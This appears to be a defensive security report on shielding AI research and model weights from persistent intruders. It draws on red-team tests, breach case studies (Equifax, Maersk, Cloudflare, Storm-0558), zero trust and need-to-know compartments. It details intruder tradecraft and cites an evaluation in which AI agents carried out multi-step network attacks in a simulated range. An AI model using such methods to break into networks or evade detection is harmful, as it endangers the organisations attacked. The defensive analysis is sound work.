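In August 2026 CISA published the results of red team tests it had run at the same time on two critical infrastructure organisations. *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (WaterISAC, 2026), a summary from the water industry's security information centre, reports that the teams used nearly identical methods. Both organisations lost control of their whole domain and their cloud services. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the government services body never noticed, even though its tools had raised alerts, because staff were dealing with thousands of false ones. The team confirmed this by reading the security staff's email.

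The water utility's staff isolated the first compromised workstations within two to twenty minutes, according to the security blog Breached.company. CISA then gave the testers a foothold so the test could continue, and they eventually reached the gateway in front of the utility's control network. Trout Software, a security vendor, points out that the gateway accepted a password from a file-transfer service, with no second factor. But the gateway blocked outbound internet connections, so the software the testers installed there could not contact them. Running that software also set off an alert, and staff quarantined the machine.

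#### How far the tests can be trusted

None of the tests compared the same network with and without segmentation, so they can't show how much segmentation affected the result. Several of the organisations asked to be tested, and CISA chooses what to publish. Organisations that volunteer are probably more careful than average, so it is more worrying that the whole domain was frequently lost.

Vendors have paid for some of the best-known controlled comparisons. In 2020 Illumio, which sells microsegmentation software, commissioned the security firm Bishop Fox to attack a test network with and without the product. Bishop Fox reported that attackers took several times longer to reach their target when the network was segmented. Academic simulations are also inconclusive because, like those in the previous section, they usually have to assume the chance that an intruder crosses from one segment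 to another.

### Equifax and Maersk

In 2017, attackers stole personal data on at least 145.5 million people from the credit-reporting company Equifax. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how they entered through a web portal where consumers disputed errors in their credit records. They found a database containing unencrypted usernames and passwords for other databases. Equifax had not isolated its databases from one another, so the attackers could use these credentials directly, and they ran about 9,000 queries. They removed the data in small amounts over encrypted connections for about 76 days before anyone noticed.

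According to a report by the majority staff of the House Oversight Committee, also from 2018, the portal needed three databases, but the attackers got into 48 unrelated ones. Rules limiting the portal to its three databases would have blocked the paths to the others, even if the attackers had the passwords. The 76 days had a separate cause. An expired certificate had stopped Equifax's device from inspecting encrypted traffic, and staff spotted the attack soon after they replaced the certificate.

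In June 2017, the destructive program NotPetya spread quickly through the undivided network of the Danish shipping company Maersk. The American and British governments attributed the program to the Russian military. It spread first through a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software, then copied itself from machine to machine without human direction. Greenberg (2018), in *The Untold Story of NotPetya, the Most Devastating Cyberattack in History*, traced the Maersk infection to a single computer in Odessa. Maersk later said it had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and put the cost at $250 million to $300 million.

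Greenberg reports that Maersk's security staff had warned about insufficient segmentation before the NotPetya attack, and that managers approved and funded improvements but never carried them out. The company's roughly 150 domain controllers were set up to copy one another, and NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

NotPetya destroyed data rather than collecting it, so the Maersk case is evidence only of how far and how fast an attack can spread. Greenberg writes that the program took down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. No security team monitoring a network reacts that quickly, so only barriers already in place could have limited the damage.

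### Stop or slow

One view is that segmentation stops any intruder who lacks a permitted path. If no rule lets traffic from the office network into the control network, an intruder in the office network cannot use a stolen password or an undisclosed flaw in the control software to get across. On this view, the red teams succeeded because of bad segmentation, such as open relays, disabled firewalls and management servers with access to everything. Where the networks were properly separated, as the control network was in the 2024 test, the team found no way across.

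The other view is that segmentation only delays an intruder. Every useful segment has a path into it, because people have to work there, and an intruder who stays for years will eventually find that path or a person who uses it. The 2022 team had a viable plan for getting into one of the systems it did not reach, and the water utility's control network was behind a gateway that accepted a reused password. Even CISA's advice to the federal agency was to use segmentation to "impede" lateral movement, and Illumio's commissioned test measured the benefit of segmentation in extra time.

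Delaying a persistent intruder achieves little if nobody is watching. If a barrier holds them up for three months, they can then copy the whole archive behind it, including everything the organisation added in the meantime. They have lost only the use of the material during the wait. That loss matters for AI research that goes out of date quickly, but it happens only once, after which the intruder is up to date.

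The same delay can help a lot if defenders are watching. If they have probability h of finding the intruder in any month, the intruder survives a three-month delay with probability (1 − h)³, which is 73% at h = 10% and 12.5% at h = 50%. If h is zero, as it practically was at the federal agency for five months, no finite delay helps.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a particular boundary has a usable path through it. A boundary that an update server, a login system or an administrator's laptop crosses every day should count as a delay, and its value depends on whether defenders detect the intruder. A boundary with no such path can stop a remote intruder, at least until someone adds an exception. Most organisations can maintain only a few boundaries without such paths, so they should put them around what they least want to lose. The evidence that a boundary can stop an intruder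 is weaker than the evidence that it can delay one, because the longest of these tests lasted eight months and a state's operation can last for years.

The water utility combined the two. The team reached its gateway because that path was permitted. The outbound rule then stopped the team's software from connecting back to the team, and the attempt triggered an alert that staff acted on. A barrier helps defenders beyond the delay it causes when it forces an intruder to do something unusual where they are watching.

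### What AI attackers do to the delay

Much of the delay in these tests came from human work. The 2022 team read network diagrams, searched public sources for the staff who looked after the sensitive systems, and worked out which accounts belonged to administrators. Software has searched for open connections for decades, but this reading and inference used to need a skilled person. AI agents can now do a growing share of it.

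The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, measured how far AI models could get through a simulated corporate network in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). A complete attack took 32 steps, and each model had a fixed budget of computation. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for a model released in August 2024 to 9.8 for one released in February 2026. Increasing the budget tenfold improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the model. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. The institute's estimates of the time a human expert would need range from 14 to 20 hours.

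The range had no active defenders and no defensive tools, and a model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The results therefore show that AI systems can cross a network, but not that they can do it unnoticed. The institute cautioned that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

How much an AI attacker reduces the value of segmentation depends on how defenders detect the attacker. If each attempted crossing carries a fixed chance of an alarm, as in the 20-compartment example, speed doesn't change the number of crossings before the first alarm, but it shortens the time between that alarm and the theft. The water utility's staff needed two to twenty minutes to isolate a machine, which is fast enough if the intruder needs several hours for the next step, but not if it needs five minutes. Against a fast attacker, defenders who rely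 on a person to read the alert would lose most of the benefit of the delay that segmentation creates.

An automatic response can recover some of it, for instance by cutting off a machine as soon as it tries a forbidden connection, but mistakes then interrupt legitimate work. AI attackers may also make forgotten rules more dangerous, because they can follow up every odd path that a human team would not think worth the time. But an agent that tries everything should also set off more alarms. Nobody has published a test that measures which effect is larger on a defended network.

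A boundary with no path through it doesn't depend on anyone's reaction time, so it works just as well against faster attackers. This is a reason to prefer a few closed boundaries with strict outbound rules to many porous ones that only slow an intruder down, especially for an AI developer whose model weights take a long time to copy out. The developer still has to let its own researchers and programs in, so the barrier on that path has to check each request.

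## Checking every request: zero-trust access and credentials that expire

A firewall between two segments controls which machines may connect, but it can't distinguish a researcher from an intruder who has taken over the researcher's account. The zero trust checks on identity, device and need are meant to make that distinction.

Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) wrote the standard description of zero trust, *Zero Trust Architecture*, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They define zero trust as a set of ideas for deciding each access request accurately and granting the least privilege needed, while treating the network as compromised. They trace the idea to a Defense Department design called "black core" and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the case against trusting machines because of their network location. John Kindervag later coined the term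 "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a researcher at the company in the earlier examples wants to open a design document on a laptop that the company manages. In one common arrangement, each laptop runs a small program called an agent, and a gateway stands in front of the document server, which communicates only with that gateway. The request then goes through these steps:

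1. The agent sends the request to the policy administrator, the component that opens and closes connections.
2. The policy administrator passes it to the policy engine, which makes the decision.
3. The policy engine compares the request with what the company knows. This includes the researcher's permissions and past behaviour, the laptop's software and missing security updates, the document's own requirements, and reports of current attacks.
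4. The policy engine grants or refuses access, and logs the decision.
5. If the answer is yes, the policy administrator sends the agent and the gateway what they need to connect, such as a session key. The gateway is the policy enforcement point, because no traffic reaches the document without passing it.
6. The researcher reads the document over an encrypted connection. The policy administrator closes the connection when the work ends, the session times out or a security alert comes in.

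In the first section's example, an intruder found a file-server administrator's credentials on an ordinary computer and used them to log in. Under zero trust, the credentials alone would fail, because the policy engine would also check the device, and administrators don't manage the server from that computer. The refusal would also leave a log entry. The intruder would do better to take over the researcher's laptop, where the identity, the device and the need for access would all look right. Only the behaviour check could then reveal the intruder, for instance if someone who normally opens ten documents a day opens 400.

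"Every request" is also a slight exaggeration, because Rose and colleagues describe a decision for each session and accept that the proof of identity behind it may date from "sometime recently". An intruder who hijacks an open session keeps its access until the session closes, although approval for one resource doesn't carry over to another. They compare the area behind an enforcement point to an airport's boarding area, where everyone has passed the same screening and nobody checks them again. Making that area smaller reduces what an intruder can reach with one approval. A single gateway in front of a whole data centre is easier to install than one per application, but anyone who gets past it may see resources they have no right to open.

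### What each control takes away from an intruder

Five controls do most of the work in such a system.

Least privilege gives each account only the permissions its task requires. Just-in-time access grants a powerful permission for a particular job and withdraws it afterwards. An administrator who needs control of a server for two hours a week would have it about 1% of the time, and a stolen account would not give an intruder that control the rest of the time. A persistent intruder can wait for those two hours or request access in the administrator's name, but the request then appears in a log and may need a colleague's approval.

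A hardware-bound credential keeps a secret key inside a chip or a small security device, which can prove that it holds the key without revealing it. A stolen password is therefore not enough to log in from elsewhere. Short-lived tokens are digital passes that a login system issues after checking a user, and they stop working after minutes or hours. Re-keying, discussed above in the FlipIt game, replaces the longer-lived passwords and keys used to obtain these tokens.

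The table uses the first section's formula for the loss, S + f × T, where S is the archive within reach, f is the new material each month, and T is the number of months the access lasts.

| Control | What it reduces | What a patient intruder can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | S and f | Collect everything the account needs for its work |
| Just-in-time access | The hours when a stolen administrator account has any power | Wait for the next approved job |
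| Hardware-bound credentials | The use of stolen credentials on other machines | Work through the victim's own machine |
| Short-lived tokens | T, for a copied token | Copy a new token, if still on the machine |
| Re-keying | T, for older stolen keys and passwords | Break in again, or stay inside the system that issues the replacements |

At the company in the earlier examples, a stolen credential that opens everything and never expires lets an intruder take 3,400 documents over two years. If the credential expires after a day and the intruder can't replace it, the loss is still about 1,003, because the intruder can take the whole archive of 1,000 on the first day. If the credential never expires but opens only a twentieth of the documents, the loss is 170. With both limits, it is about 50. Expiry protects only documents created after the credential expires, so the company needs least privilege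 to protect the archive.

### What Google rebuilt after Operation Aurora

In 2009 intruders linked to China broke into more than two dozen companies, including Google, in a campaign called Operation Aurora. Google disclosed the intrusion in January 2010 and said it had lost intellectual property. The group behind the campaign wanted the source code of account login systems, the names of the engineers who wrote it, and the places where companies kept the keys for login cookies, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel of officials and security executives that investigated major incidents.

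*BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security* (Ward, 2014) dates the start of Google's BeyondCorp project to Aurora. It begins with the usual objection to perimeter defence and reports that Google was removing its privileged internal network and moving its applications to the internet. Each application sits behind a gateway that checks every user and device. Google also put the laptops in its own buildings on a network with only slightly more access than an outside one, so an intruder gained little by being in the office.

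The larger job was taking stock of Google's workers and devices. SiliconANGLE (2018) reports that the company restructured its job roles to work out what access each kind of worker needed, and built a master inventory of employees' devices. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) reports that the inventory drew on more than 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day. Software then assigned each device to a trust tier according to its condition, and each application had a minimum tier. A laptop with a few missing updates could still open some business applications, while one with a reported infection could contact only the services that would repair it. Credentials expired sooner on devices that could open more sensitive data.

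Google began by copying its old network rules into the new system, then simulated stricter ones on real traffic to see what they would break. The simulation revealed that some supposedly shut-down services were still running. Services that couldn't move immediately got exceptions, each with a named owner and an expiry date enforced by software. These requirements address the problem of forgotten firewall rules, which defeated so many segments in CISA's tests. Google eventually required all internal web services to move behind one access proxy, which, according to another *BeyondCorp* paper, gave investigators a single log of every request. Saltonstall (2018) wrote in *Preparing for a BeyondCorp world* that the change took many teams many years.

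Google's reported results are mostly about how well it managed its own devices. Osborn and colleagues said the device data had become the most accurate the company had ever had, and that a larger share of its machines had the latest security updates. A change in a device's status typically reached the gateways in under a second. When a serious flaw called Stagefright appeared in Android phones, Google could cut off devices that might be affected before they made a request. But a typing error in the inventory could lock an employee out, and staff found it harder to work out why the system had refused someone. Google's *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN, improve security* later called the move successful. The improvements plausibly help security, but none of these results measures how much an intruder with a stolen account could still collect.

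### Cloudflare, November 2023

Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites, published an unusually detailed account of an intrusion into its systems. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas attribute the intrusion to a state in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*. Cloudflare brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, which found nothing that Cloudflare's staff had missed. Cloudflare sells zero-trust products, so it had a commercial reason to credit them, but it also published its own mistakes.

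On 18 October, intruders broke into Okta, a company that supplies login services to other businesses, and obtained credentials belonging to Cloudflare. Cloudflare replaced thousands of credentials but missed one service token and three service accounts, because staff believed that nobody used them. A support tool used the token for remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian system, which held the internal wiki and the bug tracker. One account had administrator rights over the bug tracker, another gave access to the source code store, and the third gave access to a separate cloud environment with no customer data.

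These credentials belonged to programs, which can't touch a security key to prove they are present, so the controls that protected Cloudflare's human users didn't apply. The credentials still worked nearly four weeks after the theft. If they had been tokens that expired weekly, they would have stopped working by then, even though staff had overlooked them.

The intruder started probing Cloudflare's systems on 14 November but could not get into its login service or customer dashboard. The next day they got into the Atlassian system, searched the wiki for terms such as "remote access" and "secret", and then read tickets about network access, ways around two-factor login, and Cloudflare's response to the Okta theft. On the 16th they created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, and on the 22nd they installed remote-control software on the Atlassian server.

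| Material | Opened | Total held | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug-tracker tickets | 36 | 2,059,357 | 0.002% |
| Wiki pages | 202 | 194,100 | 0.1% |
| Code repositories | 120 | 11,904 | 1% |

The intruder also copied 76 of the repositories on the Atlassian server. Cloudflare couldn't confirm whether the copies left the company, so it treated them as stolen. Almost all the repositories concerned backups, global network operations, identity, remote access and the tools that configure machines.

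These small shares reflect what the intruder chose to open in about a week, so they are weak evidence of how much the intruder could have opened. An account with administrator rights over the bug tracker could presumably have opened far more than 36 tickets, and somebody with two undisturbed years would have had time to. The access rules did limit the number of systems the intruder could reach. From the Atlassian server, the intruder tried and failed to reach a console server in a new data centre in São Paulo, even though one access rule there was not being enforced. Attempts on the systems that held internal metrics, network settings and software releases also failed. Prince and colleagues attribute these failures to access controls, firewall rules and hardware security keys.

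An automated alert went off on 23 November, two minutes after the intruder added the stolen bug-tracker account to an administrators' group. Staff disabled the account 35 minutes later and soon found the fake employee. But the intruder no longer needed the credentials, because the remote-control software was still on the server, and the last sign of the intrusion came almost 19 hours after the alert.

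Cloudflare doesn't say how much its response cost. It replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder, physically separated its test systems, and reinstalled and restarted every machine in its global network. It sent the São Paulo equipment back to the manufacturers, who found nothing, and replaced it anyway. A large part of the technical staff worked on this from 27 November to 5 January. Four overlooked credentials and a handful of documents led to all this work, mainly because the documents described how to get further in.

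Cloudflare could be fairly relaxed about the code itself because it publishes much of its code and writes openly about its algorithms. An AI developer could not, because it records most of its algorithmic insights in its wiki, tickets and repositories. A zero-trust system that confined an intruder to those three places would protect the model weights but still expose the research.

### Storm-0558 and the key that signed for everyone

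In May and June 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which several sources link to the Chinese state, read email at 22 organisations and in more than 500 personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. Google's analysts have tied the group to the people behind Operation Aurora and to the 2011 theft from the security company RSA.

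When someone logs in to a cloud service, an identity system issues a token signed with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and lets the token's owner in. Storm-0558 had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, so it could make a valid token in anybody's name without their password or device. In the terms of the NIST design, the forged tokens bypassed the policy engine because the enforcement point accepted them as decisions already made.

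The Cyber Safety Review Board found two failures behind this. The first was that the key was still active. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but it replaced consumer account keys by hand and seldom, and stopped altogether in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. It also had no alerts about the age of active keys. The second failure, which made the first far worse, was that the key worked for more than consumer email. Microsoft had started publishing its consumer and business keys in one list without properly updating the software that had to tell them apart. As a result, the key opened essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, anywhere in the world, and could have opened other Microsoft applications too. Microsoft believes that the group held back by choice, balancing what it wanted against the risk of detection.

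Nobody knows when or how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked through a file saved after a software crash. It had found no such file containing the key, but it did not publicly correct the announcement until March 2024. In 2021 the same group had spent months inside Microsoft's corporate network and looked for documents about identity systems. It got in through the compromised device of an engineer from a company Microsoft had just bought. The Board found no direct evidence connecting the two intrusions.

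The State Department, not Microsoft, found the intrusion. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that looked for unusual programs reading mailboxes. The alert depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The Commerce Department, which didn't have that licence, learned about its own losses from Microsoft a week later and couldn't review what had happened in its mailboxes.

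Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June and almost immediately saw the group trying to get back into the same mailboxes with phishing emails. Cancelling the key had ended the group's access to all the victims at once, which suggests how much harm came from missing its retirement date in 2021. If Microsoft had replaced its keys every month, as the Board suggests, a stolen key would have worked for a month at most.

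### Why the identity system decides the outcome

Cloudflare's intruder held four stolen credentials, each belonging to one user of the identity system, and got into one group of systems. Storm-0558 held a single key stolen from Microsoft, but that key belonged to the identity system itself, and with it the group could have read the mail of nearly every organisation that used the service.

In the model with 20 compartments, this is the case with probability q, where an intruder captures the shared administration layer and opens everything. The 22 organisations were separate compartments in the ordinary sense, with their own staff, rules and administrators, but even perfect restrictions on each mailbox would not have changed the result. Zero trust reduces the value of most stolen credentials, but moving every access decision into one place makes that place, and the few credentials that control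 it, more valuable to an intruder. Rose and colleagues list subversion of the decision process among the threats to a zero-trust architecture.

Several remedies therefore work by dividing the identity system. The Board lists practices that at least one large cloud provider already used:

- With a separate key for each customer, a stolen key opens one customer's data. Amazon and Oracle told the Board that they worked this way.
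- Stateful tokens are ones that the provider records in a database when it issues them. A forged token isn't in the database, so a thief would need control of the database as well as the key. Google adopted them widely after Aurora. They don't work for outside services that rely on the provider's logins.
- Bound tokens work only for one request or session, so copying them is pointless.
- Automatic replacement of keys, for example every month, limits how long a stolen one lasts.
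- Isolated key storage, in dedicated hardware where possible, makes the first theft harder.

Stateful tokens correspond to the AND design described earlier, in which an intruder has to capture two things instead of one. An AI developer could protect its model weights the same way by requiring an approval that its main login system can't issue.

By 3 July 2023 Microsoft had fixed the flaw that confused the two kinds of key, replaced its other signing keys and improved its monitoring. In November it announced a company-wide programme, the Secure Future Initiative. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), who had sat on the Board, wrote that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its basic security. In September 2024 Microsoft reported that it generated, stored and automatically replaced its token-signing keys in dedicated hardware, and that standard software checked 73%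 of the tokens issued for its own applications. These are the right things to fix, but Microsoft is reporting on its own finished work. The one outcome visible from outside was bad, though it came too early to be a fair test. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a Russian intelligence service had got into its corporate email, and it later said the intruders had also reached source code and internal systems.

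Suppliers can fail in the same way on a smaller scale. After intruders compromised Drift, a third-party chat tool, Cloudflare counted hundreds of affected organisations. It told its own customers to treat anything they had pasted into support cases as compromised.

### Government programmes: tasks completed and intruders stopped

In January 2022 the White House told federal civilian agencies to meet a set of zero-trust goals by the end of September 2024. The Defense Department's strategy of the same year divides the work into 152 activities, 91 of which make up a "target level" due by the end of September 2027. Progress on either list shows only that an agency has installed controls, and an agency can complete most of a list while a single administrator account still has access to everything.

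CISA's 2023 red-team test of a federal agency, described in the previous section, measured an outcome instead. It covered only one agency, about midway between the White House order and its deadline, so its results can't be taken to represent the whole programme. But the agency's most sensitive servers, where zero trust is supposed to put the checks, had no noticeable extra protection.

The Board's review found that the government's own security requirements did not consistently demand sound practice in managing keys or issuing tokens. A cloud service could therefore comply with the rules for federal use and still have the weakness that Storm-0558 exploited. The Board asked for stricter minimum logging requirements and for special reviews of approved services after serious incidents. The government's one clear success in the episode, the State Department's alert, depended on three years of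 experience with odd mailbox activity and a willingness to pay for better logs.

NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft of the guide it finished in 2025 as SP 1800-35, describes working zero-trust systems that NIST built with commercial partners from products already on sale. Access depends on the requester's identity and role, the device's health, the sensitivity of the resource, the location and the consistency of the user's behaviour. The guide reports functional demonstrations in phases, beginning with designs based on identity and moving on to microsegmentation and other network methods. The scenarios include one service calling another and protection for individual pieces of data. These demonstrations are better evidence than a checklist because they record what running systems did, but they test only function and don't measure how far a persistent intruder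 would get.

Cloudflare's *Everything you need to know about NIST's new guidance in "SP 1800-35"* points out that the guide focuses on designs that grant access mainly according to the privileges assigned to an identity. Those designs suit cloud services, where a customer can't install its own gateways. They also depend most heavily on the identity system, so an organisation that copies them should protect its signing keys and login administrators first.

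The demonstrations take the access policy as given. Rose and colleagues say it should be based on people's roles and the organisation's needs, but a policy engine will enforce a permissive policy just as it would a strict one. If the policy lets every researcher open every design document, an intruder with one researcher's laptop can open them all and pass every check.

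## Need-to-know compartments for research knowledge

A company that lets every researcher open every design document has checked only that its researchers are trustworthy. Intelligence agencies also check whether a trustworthy person needs a particular document. Under *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the American presidential order on classified information, a person may have access only if an agency head has found them eligible (usually called having a clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need to know the information.

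A clearance applies to a person, while need-to-know applies to a person and a piece of information together. An agency could clear 100,000 people for Top Secret and still show a given Top Secret file to only thirty of them.

### How a classified compartment works

Suppose an agency is secretly reading a foreign ministry's messages. It creates a compartment for the operation and gives it a codeword that reveals nothing about the contents. Documents carry the codeword beside their classification level, and a control office keeps the list of people who may see them.

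An analyst who needs the messages must already hold the right clearance, and someone responsible for the operation has to approve the request. A security officer then "reads in" the analyst by explaining what the compartment protects and how to handle it, and the analyst signs a further agreement. Staff work with the documents in secure rooms designed to resist eavesdropping, and they leave their phones outside. When the analyst changes jobs, the office "reads out" the analyst by removing their name from the list and reminding them that the duty of secrecy continues.

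Reading someone out of a compartment ends only their future access. The order forbids departing employees to remove classified information from the agency's control, but they still keep whatever they remember.

An agency can also lose control of information by sharing it. Under the order, an agency that receives another's classified information may normally pass it to a third agency without asking the originating agency, as long as the new recipients meet the same conditions. The originating agency can prevent this only by marking the information as needing its permission to be shared further.

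### The rules for reading and writing

An access list determines who can open a file, but not where its contents go afterwards. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted a formal definition of a secure computer system, because its test teams had concluded that patching one flaw after another would never make a system secure. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) precisely defined "security" and "compromise". Bell and LaPadula worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and by 1976 they had developed a model with two main rules.

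Every login session and every file has a label (L, C), where L is a level and C is a set of categories, which correspond to compartments. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its set contains every category in the other's set:

(L₁, C₁) dominates (L₂, C₂) if L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂

Under "no read up", a session may read a file only if the session's label dominates the file's. Under "no write down", a session may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the session's.

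Suppose the company in the earlier examples uses two levels, Internal and Restricted, and two categories, T for training methods and D for data curation. A data researcher logs in at (Restricted, {D}) and a research director at (Restricted, {T, D}).

| File | Label | Data researcher may | Research director may |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | (Internal, { }) | Read | Read |
| Data plan | (Restricted, {D}) | Read and write | Read |
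| Training recipe | (Restricted, {T}) | Do neither | Read |
| Plan for the next training run | (Restricted, {T, D}) | Write | Read and write |

The data researcher has the same level as the training recipe but can't read it, because {D} does not contain T. The researcher may add to the plan for the next run but can't read it. Many real systems forbid such blind writing because it can damage a file.

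Even a trusted director can't write to the data plan, because an intruder may have hidden malicious code in a program the director runs. That code can read the recipe with the director's permissions, but it can't copy the recipe into a file that the data team can open. It also can't send the recipe to an outside computer, provided the system gives outside computers the lowest label. To update the data plan, the director can log in again at (Restricted, {D}), where the recipe can't be read. The director can still type in a detail from memory.

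Under these two rules, even a harmless summary of the recipe cannot reach the data team, because any notes the director makes while reading the recipe must keep the category T. *Multics Security Model*, a design document for an operating system that adopted the rules, states that a label, once set, can change only by privilege or when the system takes the object back, for instance by deleting it. Someone with special permission therefore has to decide whether a summary is safe to release, and the mathematics is no help with that decision.

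Without such exceptions, a report that draws on five compartments would carry all five categories on its label, and only people on all five lists could read it. Managers would then be tempted to add more people to every list, which would undo the separation between compartments.

### When harmless summaries add up

Two summaries can together reveal something that neither reveals alone. Suppose the training team tells the data team that its ten techniques each improve efficiency by 3.0% on average. A month later, it tells the budget office that the nine older techniques average 2.5%. A thief with both summaries could calculate that the new technique improves efficiency by 10 × 3.0 − 9 × 2.5 = 7.5%, three times the average of the older ones, and would know which technique to go after.

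*Executive Order 13526* lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the items together reveal a sensitive connection that none of them reveals separately. But someone has to notice the connection, and the person who approves a summary for the budget office may never have seen the one that went to the data team.

### How RAND built its levels for insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply need-to-know to AI research in RAND's five insight security levels, and they call compartments the central organising principle. The levels rest on expert judgment. Ten experts attended a two-day workshop in May 2025, and ten more contributed separately. Eight experts also gave 45-minute interviews. Participants rated, yes or no, whether each class of attacker could use each attack vector (a route to an insight) and whether defenders could counter it. The RAND team converted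 the ratings to a five-point scale and compared the attack and defence ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strong. The team also drew on published cases, its own experience and comments from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Nobody has measured whether organisations at one of these levels lose less than those at another. The study refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix describes compartments instead, so outsiders can't check how far the experts agreed about each vector. The study lists three of its twenty participants under human spying, three under hardware security and only one under AI research. The levels are therefore probably a better guide to what would hinder a spy than to whether researchers could still do their work. Measures that slow research were also among those the experts disputed most.

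Of the 44 attack vectors, RAND took 38 from its earlier study of model weights. The six new ones are:

- former employees
- elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone in a seemingly innocent conversation
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks insights

In the first five, a person or device can get an insight just by seeing, hearing or remembering it, so firewalls and login checks do little against them.

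Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each developer to decide which insights to protect and where to draw the boundaries between compartments. They suggest possibilities such as separating new model designs from data processing, or existing capabilities from future research plans. They add that a developer can draw tighter boundaries around insights that apply to many models or will stay valuable for a long time.

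### One question about a training recipe

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented AI company. Its training team has a recipe that reaches a given capability with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr Chen works on data curation. Her team is deciding which data to prioritise, so she wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data, but she doesn't need the recipe itself.

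Without compartments, Chen asks a colleague for the recipe, and the colleague pastes all of it into a chat channel that dozens of employees can see. Chen downloads it to her laptop. An intruder in her account, or in the account of anyone else in the channel, would get the recipe. The company has no record of how many copies exist.

**ISL1.** The company encrypts and logs its messages and asks for a second proof of identity at login. These measures make Chen's account harder to steal, but any employee can still open any research repository, so she reads the full recipe there. An intruder in her account gets the recipe and everyone else's research as well.

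**ISL2.** Managers now share sensitive research only with people who need it. Chen's manager passes her question to the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. An intruder in her account gets the data team's files and this summary. The limit depends on managers' habits, and no system would stop a hurried team leader from sending the whole recipe.

**ISL3.** The training team's compartment is now ALPINE and the data team's is SUMMIT. The company treats the key to these codewords as sensitive. It keeps a formal list of each compartment's members, which the login system enforces. (One table in the study includes such lists at ISL2, but the study's detailed descriptions put them at ISL3.) Members sign an agreement that names the compartment. With the approval of ALPINE's owner, an ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques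 and settings, and sends it through a logged channel. The monitoring system raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before.

An intruder in Chen's account gets almost the same material as at ISL2, but the limit no longer depends on managers' discipline. Defenders can also now notice the pattern if the intruder uses her account to request material from several compartments. In the model with 20 compartments, this raises d, the chance of detecting each crossing.

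**ISL4.** Each compartment has its own encryption keys and, where feasible, its own system for managing them. Two authorised ALPINE staff must approve the summary, and Chen's copy contains a marker that identifies her as the recipient. The operating system also tags every file that Chen derives from the summary, a technique called file tainting, and blocks tagged files from being written to forbidden places, such as a USB stick, without a logged exemption. This resembles "no write down", but text that somebody retypes from memory isn't tagged.

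The intruder in her account can still read SUMMIT's files and the summary, but an intruder with much wider access now gains little more. According to the study, even full control of every SUMMIT server "yields nothing about ALPINE", although it would yield the summary, which the company has re-encrypted with SUMMIT's keys. The intruder cannot read the recipe without also capturing ALPINE's keys. Separate keys therefore reduce q, the chance that one capture opens every compartment.

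At ISL5, the two teams work in separate shielded facilities and nobody belongs to both compartments. The compartments buy from different suppliers, so one tampered product doesn't expose all of them. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content pass on her request, two ALPINE researchers write the summary, and a security officer reviews it. Two people then carry it to SUMMIT on removable media. An intruder would have to recruit Chen or break into SUMMIT's isolated facility, and would still get only SUMMIT's material and the summary.

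An intruder in this one account therefore gets roughly the same material at ISL2 and every higher level. The higher levels mostly make the limit hold against attackers who can trick managers, capture administration systems or recruit staff. A developer mainly worried about stolen accounts could get much of the benefit from ISL2 and ISL3, which are also much cheaper.

The summary gets through at every level, and a persistent intruder in SUMMIT would collect each new one. Suppose a thief knows that the recipe is one of 1,000 plausible combinations of settings, and that each summary rules out half of those remaining. One summary leaves 500 combinations, but ten leave only one (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so at one summary a month the thief would have the recipe in ten months. Real summaries overlap and would rule out fewer, but a thief with enough computing power could stop early and test the last dozen combinations.

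The monitoring in RAND's framework looks for unusual transfers, such as repeated copying from several compartments to one place. A monthly summary to a team that needs it would look normal. The company would have to compare each new summary with everything it had already sent to SUMMIT, which would take much longer than approving summaries one at a time.

### A planted employee

State intelligence services sometimes train their own people to be strong candidates for sensitive roles before they apply. Most of the controls in the previous sections do little against such an employee, whose account, laptop and reasons for opening each document are all genuine. Behavioural monitoring has little to detect if the employee reads only what the job requires.

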